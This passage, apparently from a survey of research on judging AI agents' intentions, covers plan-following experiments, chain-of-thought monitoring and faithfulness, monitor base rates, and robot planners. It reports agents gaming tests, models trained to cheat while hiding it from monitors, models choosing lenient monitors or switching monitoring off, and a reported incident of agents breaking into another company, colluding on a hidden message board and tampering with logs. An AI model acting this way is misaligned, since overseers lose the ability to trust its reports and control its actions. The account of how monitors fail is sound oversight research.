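
All this assumes that the written goal governs what the agent does. But the model that reads the goal may have acquired other tendencies in its own training, as Arghal and colleagues suspect of the model that kept picking up useless keys. A commenter on Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, raised a related worry. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had been concerned about attacks on the underlying model in a partly similar scheme, and his remedies required a lot of resources, but the commenter saw no comparable discussion for language agents.

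### How often agents carry out the plans they declare

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) ran the same models under three conditions to test whether agents follow the plans they declare. In *Flat ReAct*, the agent runs the usual ReAct loop without declaring a plan. In *Plan+ReAct*, the model chooses a type of plan and writes one, and the scaffold adds it to the input of the same loop. In *Planning-as-Routing*, the model declares a type of plan, and a program designed for that type then controls the order of the work.

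The experiments used four collections of tasks. The 134 tasks taken from ALFWorld are household chores in a text-only simulated home. Mind2Web (1,341 tasks) and WebArena (204) involve using websites, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software issues to fix.

A rule-based verifier checked whether each Plan+ReAct agent carried out its plan. The verifier removes text that doesn't describe an action and then tries to match every remaining step to something the agent did, in the declared order. Extra actions between steps do no harm, but a single missing or misplaced step is enough for the run to fail. These are the shares of runs that passed:

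| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

(The abstract gives a range of 22–45% for three of the benchmarks, which leaves out Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench.)

Agents kept to long plans less often than to short ones. On ALFWorld, depending on the model, they carried out 36.5–49.6% of plans with four or five steps, 4.8–21.4% of plans with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Agents may lose track of a plan as the work goes on, but the test also gets harder with each added step because a single missed step counts as failure. If DeepSeek had the same chance of carrying out each step regardless of plan length, its 36.7% on plans with four or five steps would imply roughly 24% on plans with six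 or seven, close to the actual 21.4%. For Gemma, the same calculation predicts a fall from 49.6% to about 36%, but the actual figure was 4.8%. The strictness of the test therefore accounts for most of DeepSeek's decline over this range but only a small part of Gemma's.

### When a broken plan means a changed intention

An agent can depart from its declared plan without any important change in its intentions. One of the published ALFWorld plans was to take a pepper shaker from the countertop, go to a drawer, open it and put the shaker in. If the drawer had already been open, a sensible agent would have skipped opening it, and a strict verifier would have counted the plan as broken. A numbered list also imposes an order on steps that may not need one. Goal graphs avoid this problem because they allow independent prerequisites to come in either order.

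In other cases the agent changes part of its plan for a good reason. Bratman and colleagues included a filter override in their agent design to allow such changes. For example, an agent that plans to use a particular mug and finds it broken may take another mug and still intend to make coffee. It has dropped an intention about the means but kept the one about the end. A verdict that the plan was "broken" does not distinguish this from giving up on the coffee.

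People also find these cases hard to judge. Two annotators independently assessed 100 Plan+ReAct runs on ALFWorld and agreed on 71% of them. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.35. The verifier's kappa with the two annotators was 0.31 and 0.34. The verifier therefore agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, but its verdict on a single run is weak evidence.

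An agent can also carry out every step in order and still have changed its purpose. Oota and colleagues' verifier does not check whether an action had the right effect. If the invoice agent's plan is to open the file, edit the function and run the test, the agent could edit the function so that it always returns the total the test expects. Every step would match the plan, but the function would be wrong for every other invoice. To understand either case, the inspector has to look at what the agent had just observed and what its edit would accomplish. The agent's reasoning text may also offer an explanation, if it is reliable.

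### Software that enforces the plan

Planning-as-Routing has a separate program, or executor, for each of four types of plan. The *predefined* executor carries out a complete plan without revising it, and the *sequential* one revises the remaining steps after each result. The *hierarchical* executor divides the task into subgoals and assigns them to separate workers. The *search* executor writes several plans, tries each one from a fresh start, and has a language model choose the best run. The executor logs which step it dispatched and when, so the inspector no longer has to guess which step the agent is on.

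DeepSeek's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 0.48 with Plan+ReAct to 0.92 with the search executor. This gain is weaker evidence for enforcing plans than it appears, because the search executor tried about 3.3 plans per task. The predefined executor, the most direct test of following a written plan, reached only 0.56. The hierarchical executor reached 0.84 without running rival plans, so dividing the task into subgoals seems to have helped more than keeping strictly to a list. Extra attempts don't fully explain search's advantage. When Oota and colleagues gave the Flat ReAct agents three attempts and the same judge, search's success rate was still 0.12 to 0.38 higher, depending on the model.

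The gains were smaller on other benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek scored 0.36 with Plan+ReAct and 0.44 with the hierarchical executor. On Mind2Web, it solved 5.7% of tasks with its best executor, about the same as without a plan.

Even an enforced plan is an imperfect forecast of what the agent will do. DeepSeek's hierarchical plans for ALFWorld had about 13 executable steps on average. The agent succeeded in 84% of tasks but completed every step within the action limit in only 37%, so an inspector who took the plans literally would often expect steps that never happened.

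The type of plan that a model chooses doesn't reveal much about the task. When DeepSeek chose for itself, its success on ALFWorld was 0.72, well below the 0.92 it achieved by always using search. Oota and colleagues also shuffled each model's choices among the tasks and found no reliable evidence that the original choices suited the tasks better. The models seem to have general preferences for certain types of plan.

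### Instructed plans and trained habits

If an agent follows its plan perfectly, it might still have done the same thing without one. Liu and colleagues investigated this by changing the plan in SWE-agent's system prompt. They analysed 21,120 runs with four models, GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, all from 2025 or earlier. The agents worked on 497 software issues from SWE-bench Verified and 31 from the harder SWE-bench Pro, under eight settings:

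- the standard plan: navigate the code, reproduce the bug, patch the code, validate the patch
- no plan
- the standard plan without reproduction
- the standard plan without validation
- the standard plan with the project's existing tests run at the beginning and end
- the standard plan with a summary of the changes at the end
- a reordered plan, with the patch before reproduction
- the standard plan with a reminder every five steps

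Liu and colleagues assigned each action to a phase and calculated a compliance score from three fractions:

```
PPC = planned phases that occur / all planned phases
POC = planned phases that first occur in the right order / all planned phases
PPF = planned phases / (planned phases + other phases that occur)

PC  = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3)
```

POC is based on the largest set of phases whose first occurrences are in the planned order. One agent read some files, edited the code and submitted a patch that didn't fix the bug. It skipped reproduction and validation, so its PPC and POC were both 0.5. Its PPF was 1, which gives a compliance score of about 0.63. Another agent, which also failed to fix its bug, tried to reproduce the bug before reading the code. It covered all four phases, but only three were in order, so its POC was 0.75.

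This score gives partial credit and uses very broad phases, so it isn't comparable to the pass rates on Oota and colleagues' stricter test. Broad phases are also much easier to label. Two annotators and the automatic labels agreed almost perfectly on which phase an action belonged to (Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure for more than two raters, was 0.99).

Without a plan, Devstral-small still went through most of the standard workflow. GPT-5 mini also followed much of it, often without reproducing the bug, while the two DeepSeek models mostly read code and patched it. Devstral-small apparently learned the workflow in training, so its compliance with the standard plan is weak evidence that the plan controls its behaviour. An inspector who saw only a plan and matching actions could easily overestimate the plan's influence.

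A plan that conflicts with the model's habits is a better test. When the plan put patching before reproducing the bug, Devstral-small usually reproduced it first anyway, whereas DeepSeek-V3, which had no such habit, often went straight to the patch. Plans still had some effect on Devstral-small, which reproduced bugs less consistently when the plan omitted that phase than when it had no plan.

DeepSeek-R1 complied least with the standard plan, yet its success rate dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues removed the plan. The plan evidently influenced the agent's work without guiding it, just as the intention of the person who shook from nerves influenced what happened without guiding it.

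Liu and colleagues conclude that a bad, incomplete plan is worse than no plan, although the effect varied between models. Some of DeepSeek-R1's losses came from badly formatted commands, which eventually ended 349 of its runs without the reproduction phase. Adding a sensible phase could also hurt performance. DeepSeek-V3 did worse when the plan started with running the existing tests, perhaps because their long output drew it away from the bug.

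All four models succeeded more often when the standard plan was repeated every five steps, though compliance rose clearly only for DeepSeek-V3. The improvement is consistent with the idea that an instruction at the start of a long history gradually loses influence. It does not show that the agents had stopped using the plan, because a reminder may also help by interrupting unproductive work.

Some departures from the plan were useful. Without a plan, each model fixed between 11 and 34 issues that it had failed to fix with the standard plan. After Liu and colleagues allowed for random variation between runs, 4 to 16 such issues per model remained. In the cases they examined, the agent with the plan had written a faulty reproduction test and then kept changing the code to satisfy it. The agent without the plan skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. Liu and colleagues point out that it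 may have managed this because the model had seen the solution in training. On SWE-bench Pro, where that is less likely, compliance with the plan was 13% lower on average, but the issues there are also harder and the sample is small.

### How long a plan keeps its influence

Behaviour alone cannot show whether a plan in the history still affects the model. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, therefore compared the model's activations with and without the plan, using a method they call *replay pairing*. Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, carries out a chore in ALFWorld. Before its second action, the scaffold asks it for a step-by-step plan, and the request and the reply stay in the history. The researchers then give the model a second version of the history, with the same reasoning, actions and observations but without the request and the plan. Just before each action, they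 record the activations for both versions and calculate:

```
contrast(s, ℓ) = 1 − cos( h_A(s, ℓ), h_B(s, ℓ) )
```

Here h_A is the list of activations at action s and layer ℓ with the plan exchange in the history, and h_B is the corresponding list without it. The cosine measures how similar the two lists are in direction. The contrast is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96 and the contrast is 0.04.

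The contrast averaged 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second, across 15 layers and 80 tasks. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, on 20 tasks, it fell from 0.382 to 0.068. Before the plan, the contrast was practically zero because the two histories were still identical.

Mehta and Datta explain why these figures don't show that the model forgets its plan after one action. The two histories differ in length and in the position of every later word, and only one contains a request for a plan. Some of the contrast at the first action may come from those differences instead of the plan's content. From the second action on, both versions also contain reasoning and an action that the model produced while the plan was in its context. If that reasoning includes "next I need to heat the mug", the version without the plan still contains part of it. The contrast would then fall even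 if the plan still governed everything the agent did. Mehta and Datta suggest controls such as a shuffled plan or filler text of the same length, which would help isolate the effect of the plan's content.

In Qwen3-32B, which writes out longer reasoning before it acts, the contrast grew over the run instead of declining, and reached about 0.13 at the latest actions measured. That result comes from 15 tasks with longer runs, so the models can't be compared directly.

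Mehta and Datta also looked at 31 runs in which a language-model judge had found poor alignment between plan and action. In 74.2% of them, the contrast fell below 0.05 before the first departure the judge identified. Since the contrast drops early in Llama runs generally, this order is weak evidence that a low contrast predicts a departure.

### Deleting the history around a plan

Mehta and Datta tested separately what happens when a scaffold really does delete old messages. They ran Llama-3.1-70B five times on each of 30 ALFWorld tasks under four policies:

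| What the agent kept | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Full history | 56.7% |
| System prompt and four latest messages | 22.0% |
| The same, with the plan exchange | 20.7% |
| The same, with occasional reminders of the plan | 24.7% |

Keeping the plan did not make up for losing the rest of the history. Mehta and Datta give no error bars because the task-by-task results no longer exist. The small differences in results between the three shortened histories may well be due to chance, but the gap between those three and the full history is much larger. A likely reason is that a step such as "take the mug from the countertop" does little to help an agent that has lost the record of which countertops it has searched.

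In another experiment on 30 tasks, repeatedly putting the plan back into the input changed the number of solved tasks by at most one. Reminders helped more in SWE-agent, possibly because its plans are of a different kind. SWE-agent's plan is a general workflow that stays valid throughout a repair, whereas a household plan names specific objects and places and can become wrong as soon as the agent opens an empty cupboard.

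Mehta and Datta advise developers to preserve the goal, the constraints, recent observations, important tool results and unfinished subgoals, as well as the plan. An inspector needs the same information to predict what the agent will do next, because a step may call for different actions depending on what the agent has already found.

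## Reasoning text as a record of intention

When an agent departs from its plan, the text its model wrote just beforehand may show why. Many language models now write at length before they answer or act, and this text is called their *chain of thought*. Suppose the invented coding agent, just before changing the expected total in the test, writes that repairing the function would take too long and that a new total would make the test pass. An inspector could then conclude that the agent had dropped its intention to repair the function. If the agent had instead written that the old total looked like a typing error, the same edit would look like an honest mistake.

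A model writes a chain of thought while making a decision, and the scaffold may keep it in the history or delete it before the next call, so it is not always a stored plan. The text often includes options that the model later rejects, so an inspector also has to work out which one the agent chose.

Much of the current work builds on two papers from 2025. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al.) showed that a monitor with access to the chain of thought could reliably catch models cheating on coding tasks. Korbak and colleagues called this kind of oversight a "new and fragile opportunity" in the title of their paper. Some of the fragility comes from training. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites both papers for the warning that penalising particular content in the chain of thought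 can teach a model to hide a bad intention instead of changing its behaviour.

### What a monitor receives and returns

A chain-of-thought monitor is usually a second language model that looks for a particular kind of conduct in the record of a run. Golchin and Wetter (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 as the monitor in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*. It received the user's request and everything the acting model produced, including its reasoning text, actions and final answer. For each case it flagged, it returned a reason, a severity level, an exact quotation as evidence and a short summary.

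A monitor might be asked whether the invoice agent made the test pass without repairing the function. A good monitor would answer yes and quote the sentence in which the model proposed a new total. A person could find that sentence in the transcript without having to trust the monitor. But the quotation would prove only that the model wrote the sentence, not that the sentence explains the edit.

Some monitors receive only the actions, and others only the chain of thought. Comparing their results shows how much the reasoning text contributes, which Davies and Bearman call *uplift*. The uplift might be small for the invoice agent, because the edit to the test is visible in its actions. Reasoning text matters more when the conduct looks innocent from outside. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model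 that deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, where the wrong answers are worrying only because they are deliberate.

### Why a useful text may still be unfaithful

An inspector can assess a chain of thought for faithfulness and monitorability. Faithfulness is how closely the text reflects the process that produced the action, while monitorability is how well an observer can predict some property of the agent's behaviour from what it can read. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a monitor had a perfect score although nobody could establish that the text was faithful.

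Researchers gave DeepSeek-14B, an openly available reasoning model, multiple-choice questions with and without a false claim that an expert endorsed one of the wrong options. When asked about Pope Urban II's discussion of Jerusalem, the model correctly connected it with pilgrimage, but it switched to the reconstruction of trade routes when the prompt attributed that answer to a "Stanford professor". In 48 cases, the model answered correctly without the claim but gave the endorsed wrong answer with it.

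A GPT-5.4 monitor then classified 22 cases, half of which involved a switch, and got all of them right. But the monitor also had the correct answers, and all the switched cases and none of the others ended with the wrong option, so simply checking whether each final answer was correct would also have classified all 22 correctly. Most of the reasoning texts mentioned the expert, but a mention doesn't show that the text describes how the claim affected the answer. Li and colleagues tried seven tests to find a specific place in the network where the claim had its effect, and none isolated one.

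In a second study by Li and colleagues, models analysed code for security flaws. A probe found a pattern in DeepSeek-14B's activations associated with identifying a flaw. Removing that pattern changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 cases for random patterns (p = 0.051). This is modest evidence that the stated reasoning has a counterpart in the computation behind the answer.

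Three OpenAI models then judged the quality of the same analyses. They had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, but their majority verdict was right only 42% of the time. Calling every analysis correct would have been right 53% of the time. In one case, all three models accepted a coherent but technically wrong explanation of a memory error. Two people who assessed the analyses agreed with each other moderately well, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies with the monitoring models.

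A company that wants to flag answers swayed by false authority can use a monitor that has proved accurate on such cases, even if the reasoning text is not faithful. An inspector who wants to find out what the agent intended also needs some evidence that the text is faithful. Li and colleagues recommend that anyone making a claim about oversight list each step between the model's computation and the monitor's verdict, and state whether they have evidence for that step or are assuming it.

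A text can be unfaithful in several ways, and Davies and Bearman match each with a test:

- The model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. Researchers add a cue that demonstrably sways the answer and check whether the text mentions it.
- The model may need the extra computation that writing makes possible, although the words don't describe that computation. Researchers alter the text and see whether performance suffers as expected.
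- The exact wording may carry information that an ordinary reader would miss. Researchers paraphrase the text and see whether performance drops.

No single test detects all three. Passing the cue test, for example, doesn't rule out hidden information in the wording.

### Measuring monitorability

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a way to measure monitorability in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), and several of the 2026 papers build on it. Bürger and colleagues sort the properties that a monitor may have to predict into three types:

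- *Outcome*: does the output have some property? For example, does the agent's code cheat on its tests?
- *Process*: what steps did the model take? For example, did it use a certain theorem to solve a maths problem?
- *Influence*: did a particular factor affect the answer? For example, did the model choose an option because of a hint in the prompt?

Questions about intention are closest to the influence type, which is also the hardest to score. Researchers can run the code to see whether it cheats, but they can't observe directly which answers a hint influenced. They therefore run the model many times with the hint and many times without it, and compare how often it chooses the hinted option:

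```
R     = (rate with hint − rate without hint) / rate with hint
score = min(1, mention rate / R)
```

R is a lower bound on the share of hinted answers that the hint influenced. The mention rate is the share of those same answers whose reasoning text acknowledges the hint's influence.

Suppose the model chooses the hinted option in 60 of 100 runs with the hint and in 15 of 100 without it. About 15 of the 60 choices might have happened anyway, so the hint influenced at least 45, and R is 45/60, or 0.75. If the text mentions the hint in 18 of the 60 runs, the mention rate is 18/60, or 0.30, and the score is 0.30/0.75, or 0.4. This means the text mentions the hint 40% as often as the minimum we would expect from a monitorable model.

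A monitor that always reported an influence would get a perfect score on this measure, so Guan and colleagues also use a true-negative rate, the share of uninfluenced cases in which the monitor correctly reports no influence. Bürger and colleagues omit this rate because uninfluenced cases are hard to identify. The hint may have had some effect even in a run that ended with another option.

A model could get a perfect score without acknowledging the hint every time it influenced an answer. If the hint had actually influenced all 60 answers, acknowledging it in 45 would be enough for a score of 1. The method also can't identify which 45 of the 60 answers the hint changed. The score describes how a model behaves on a type of task, so an inspector investigating one suspicious edit can't use it to tell whether the text before that edit left something out.

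Guan and colleagues' results support giving monitors plenty to read. Their best monitor was GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and access to the whole session, so Golchin and Wetter used the same set-up. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites Guan and colleagues' study, among others, as evidence that access to the chain of thought often improves monitoring substantially. But Bürger and colleagues found that monitoring can fail even on tasks that a model cannot do without written reasoning.

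### From reasoning to conclusion to action

If an agent's text points to one action and the agent takes another, the agent may have failed to act on its conclusion, or the conclusion may not have followed from its reasoning. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) separated these two failures by having language models play Texas Hold'em poker.

Wang first extracted each conclusion from the model's free text with a simple program that searched for phrases such as "should raise". The extracted conclusion contradicted the action in 26.4% of the usable cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 22.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. But the program usually took the last phrase it recognised, so if a model wrote that raising was best although it could also call, the program might record "call" as the model's conclusion.

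When Wang read the conclusion from a line labelled "DECISION", the rate of inconsistency between conclusion and action fell to 0.7% for Haiku and 1.8% for Gemini. It was 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner, although only 62% of that model's responses included the line. Nearly all of the apparent inconsistency had come from how Wang's first program read the text.

This is far better than the track record of the declared plans that Oota and colleagues studied, most of which the agents failed to carry out in full. The comparison is a little unfair, because a poker decision has one step and the model states it in the same reply as the action. Wang also didn't edit any decision lines to see whether the actions changed with them, so the lines predict the actions very well but may not control them.

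To examine the reasoning behind the models' conclusions, Wang asked them to write down their estimated chance of winning, the *pot odds* (roughly, the chance of winning at which a call breaks even), a rule and a decision. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, to raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise to call. In one hand Haiku estimated its chance of winning at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. The gap was more than 0.05, so the rule required a raise, but Haiku decided to call and explained that its hand had only "marginal strength".

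Haiku misapplied its own stated rule in this way in 218 of 1,928 decisions (11.3%), and in all but one of those it chose the more cautious action. If it were just bad at comparing numbers, we would expect mistakes in both directions. In a separate experiment, the rate fell from 13.9% to 6.8% when Wang told it to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats. DeepSeek-Reasoner misapplied the rule in only 3.1% of decisions.

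The gap is therefore mostly between reasoning and conclusion. An inspector who read only Haiku's numbers and rule would often expect a raise that never came. A tendency towards caution also affected the decision. The remark about marginal strength hints at this tendency, but the rule does not include it. For the invoice agent, a separate line stating what it is about to do would probably help an inspector predict the edit. To learn why it chose that edit, the inspector would still have to check whether the decision follows from the reasons above it.

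### Self-reports and training

Some developers might prefer the acting model to report its own misconduct, since a monitor that checks a run only after it ends can't prevent harm done during it. Golchin and Wetter tested self-reporting in four models, each of which could call a tool to send a report to an AI or human monitor. The tasks contained hints or personal details that tended to elicit sycophancy, cheating or bias, and GPT-5 judged separately which cases warranted a report.

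When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16% of the warranted cases on average. Rewarding them for using the tools produced more reports than there were warranted cases, but the models never reported a case that GPT-5 considered highly serious. The models also differed widely. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made no reports when reporting was optional. When the researchers required at least one tool call, it made reports at about 22% of the warranted rate in the version with two monitors. The model gpt-oss-120b sent reports in about 72% of all cases, although only about 57% warranted one.

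In another version, the models had a reward for using the tools, but their first two calls failed. When it had two monitors to choose from, DeepSeek-V4-Pro switched monitoring off in 47% of these runs, while Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in at most 3%. Self-reporting results from one model therefore don't reliably predict how another will behave.

The reports may themselves be unfaithful. Most models preferred the AI monitor and said it was more efficient or less of a burden, although the tool descriptions mentioned neither. When Golchin and Wetter also offered junior, senior and lead human monitors, the models rarely chose the senior ones and almost never the lead. Golchin and Wetter conclude that the models preferred whichever monitor seemed most lenient. But the models had often rated their own misconduct as minor, and people also send minor matters to junior staff. If the models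 chose monitors on a similar basis, their explanations could be partly accurate, though their ratings would still be wrong.

Anwar and colleagues tried to make the chain of thought itself more informative through training. Their method rewards a chain of thought for helping to predict the particular output that follows it. For each prompt, the model produces several chains of thought with their outputs, and the training program calculates:

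```
reward = [ log p(output | prompt, its own chain of thought)
           − log( average of p(output | prompt, chain of thought)
                  over all the chains sampled for that prompt ) ]
         / length of output
```

If an output has probability 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.25 on average across all the sampled chains, the difference in natural logarithms is about 1.16, so the reward is positive. If every chain made the output equally likely, the reward would be zero, because knowing which chain the model wrote wouldn't help an observer predict the output. A constraint limits how far the model can change the output that follows a given chain, so it can't easily earn the reward by inventing a private code.

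In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues started with a model that they had trained to cheat on programming tasks while concealing this from a monitor. These were the average results:

| Model | Runs with cheating | Cheating that the monitor caught | Other runs that it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After training with the constraint | 26.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
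| After training without the constraint | 10.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

The monitor caught much more of the remaining cheating, but the training had also changed what the model did. With the constraint, the model solved the task properly in 48.6% of runs, up from 11.2%. Many of the new chains of thought therefore accompany different behaviour, so they don't just make previously hidden reasoning visible.

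A second experiment used a customer-service model that had learned to deny product defects. The new training reduced its denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of the runs that involved a defect. A monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, compared with 39.5% of denials before the training. Researchers deliberately created the concealment in both experiments, and nobody has yet shown that the method works on concealment that arises on its own in stronger agents.

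### When misconduct is rare

A monitor that is right about most runs can still be wrong in most of its alarms. Suppose it catches 95% of bad runs, raises a false alarm on 1% of good ones, and 1 run in 10,000 is bad. In a million runs:

```
bad runs:      100      true alarms:   95%  of 100      =     95
good runs: 999,900      false alarms:   1%  of 999,900  =  9,999
```

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or about one in 106. If a person needed five minutes to check each alarm, the whole set would take about 840 hours. With a monitor that raised a tenth as many false alarms, roughly 11 of every 12 alarms would still be false.

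An alarm's usefulness depends heavily on how common the misconduct is. The model that Anwar and colleagues trained with the constraint cheated in 26.6% of runs, and the monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating while flagging 3.9% of the other runs. At those rates, about 78% of its alarms would be correct. If only 1 run in 10,000 involved cheating and the monitor performed the same way, only about 1 alarm in 1,040 would be correct. A monitor that performs well in an experiment where misconduct is common may therefore be of little use on ordinary traffic.

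A second check can remove most false alarms. If another monitor with the same error rates examined the 10,094 alarms in the first example, about 90 real ones and 100 false ones would remain, assuming the two monitors make mistakes independently. But two language models that read the same misleading sentence may well make the same mistake, so it would be better to base the second check on different evidence, such as whether the code in the function changed.

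### Reconstructing a motive from the records

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later let outside researchers examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

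In a summary with the same title as the report, Greenblatt (2026) explains that about 1,200 agents, each in its own isolated environment, had been using an unsanctioned message board. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages there. With these records, investigators could compare what agents wrote to each other with what they did over several days.

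The technology company noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the agents' reconstructed motive was to understand how the test's scoring program worked. The investigators thought this was more likely to be the main motive than stealing the answers, but they said only that it seemed to be the attack's purpose. Greenblatt reports that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheating. This behaviour fits the explanation and makes it more credible than a few sentences of reasoning text would on their own.

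Still, the records are not entirely trustworthy. Greenblatt reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs, and according to noze's summary, 7% of the transcripts examined were fake. An inspector has to establish that a transcript is genuine before asking whether its reasoning is faithful. A motive for the group may also not apply to every member, since noze reports that about 700 of the 1,200 agents took part in the attack.

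The investigators had little time, and OpenAI controlled their access. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, OpenAI redacted nothing that mattered to their conclusions. They describe their work as an attempt to form an independent understanding of the agents' behaviour. METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, The Decoder reports. A full investigation would also examine whether an agent had tried to deceive people, whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the misconduct. The agents' desire to understand a scoring program may explain what they did that week, but not why training had produced agents that would break into another company to do it.

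Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI thinks its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the activity if it had been running at the time. This is the developer's own judgment about a hypothetical, and it applies only as long as the models keep writing reasoning that a monitor can use.

### What OpenAI reports about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, in September 2026. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI as reporting "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" in the system card, which describes the model and its safety tests. OpenAI also reports that Astra can do many more tasks than earlier models without writing any chain of thought, and its tests suggest that Astra's chain of thought is less faithful than a previous model's in some scenarios.

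Astra is also much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 Thinking at controlling what appears in its chain of thought. Davies and Bearman point out that a model with this ability won't necessarily use it to conceal anything. To hide something, it would have to disguise its reasoning while still completing the task. But if an agent can control its reasoning text, an inspector has less reason to trust reasoning that looks innocent.

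All these findings come from OpenAI's own tests, and OpenAI has not confirmed what caused the decline. On 3 September 2026, Fortune reported that safety experts were worried about a novel design in Astra. Press reports describe the design as a *looped transformer*, which sends its activations through some of the same layers repeatedly so that it can do more computation before it writes the next word. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed these reports. If they are correct, the design could help explain why Astra needs less written reasoning, but training might also have contributed.

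A week after the Fortune article, Greenblatt and two co-authors at Redwood Research proposed a way to make such changes easier to track. Developers would report a model's *opaque serial depth*, the length of the longest computation it can perform without readable intermediate steps, and outsiders would verify the figure. The proposal is not evidence about Astra's architecture. If a model does more of its planning without writing it down, an inspector will have to look for those plans in its activations.

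Other developers report smaller changes. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models but still considers the model's chain of thought legible and informative. Anthropic measured a slight increase in Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to control its chain of thought. The three companies use different tests, so their results can't be used to rank the models. Reasoning text can also be hard to read, which is presumably why OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the agents' original reasoning in a report on another case of agent misconduct.

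### Who can read the raw text

Anyone who runs an openly available model can usually read its raw chain of thought, as Li and colleagues did with DeepSeek-14B. Customers of the large AI companies often receive a summary instead, possibly written by another model. Li and colleagues warn that a summary can omit hesitation, backtracking and self-correction, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. This matters to an inspector checking whether an agent's intention changed. A summary of the invoice agent's reasoning might read "updated the test and confirmed that it passes" and omit the point where the agent gave up on the function.

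Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the companies' documentation:

| Company | What Ansari lists as available to customers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Summaries only |
| Google | Full reasoning in one of its web consoles, but only a cryptographic signature through the programming interface |
| Anthropic | Raw reasoning, a summary or a signature only, depending on the setting |

The entry for Anthropic needs some caution, because a setting that returns reasoning text could still return text that is incomplete or processed. Davies and Bearman give OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic only partial marks for third-party access to raw reasoning and details of model architecture.

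The companies have reasons to withhold the raw text. Competitors could use it to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend giving access to qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers, governments and evaluators who work inside the companies. Developers participating in METR's pilot assessment of frontier risks have already shared internal models and their raw chains of thought under agreed terms. Outsiders need the raw text to reproduce a developer's monitorability scores.

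## Robots that pair a slow planner with a fast controller

A coding agent acts by writing commands, so an inspector can compare its reasoning with the command that followed, both as text. A robot acts by moving its joints, so a sentence like "pick up the parcel" has to be converted into numbers that control the motors, and the sentence doesn't specify much of the movement.

Many recent robots run on a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Speed is a common reason for separating planning from movement. Robots and self-driving cars may need 1 to 15 decisions a second, according to *Fast-ThinkAct* (Huang, Man and colleagues, 2026), but a model that writes long reasoning can take several seconds over each one. A slow part of the system therefore works out what to do next while a fast part works out how to move. How much of the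 robot's plan an inspector can see depends largely on what passes between the two parts.

### Passing a written subtask

*π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence. Its planner uses the camera images, the overall task and the earlier subtasks to write the next subtask as an ordinary sentence. If the task is to clean the kitchen, the subtask might be "open the fridge door". The controller, called an *action expert*, then generates 50 small steps of movement at a time. The robot executes 15 or 25 of them before it switches to a newer batch. Most of the company's robots take 50 steps a second, so they get new movements every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

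The sentence about the fridge does not specify how the arm should grip the handle, so a second model can generate *subgoal images*, which show what the cameras should see a few seconds later. The system generates new images when the subtask changes or after four seconds. An inspector can read the sentence and look at the images, which may show the intended grip.

People can replace the planner's sentences with their own. Ai and colleagues did this to coach a robot through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. An inspector could likewise change a subtask and see whether the robot's movement changes with it. In four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data, people gave the robot sequences of three to six instructions, and it followed them more successfully than the company's two previous models did. The rooms were cluttered and the robot could have done many other things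 in them, so the sentences evidently influenced its behaviour.

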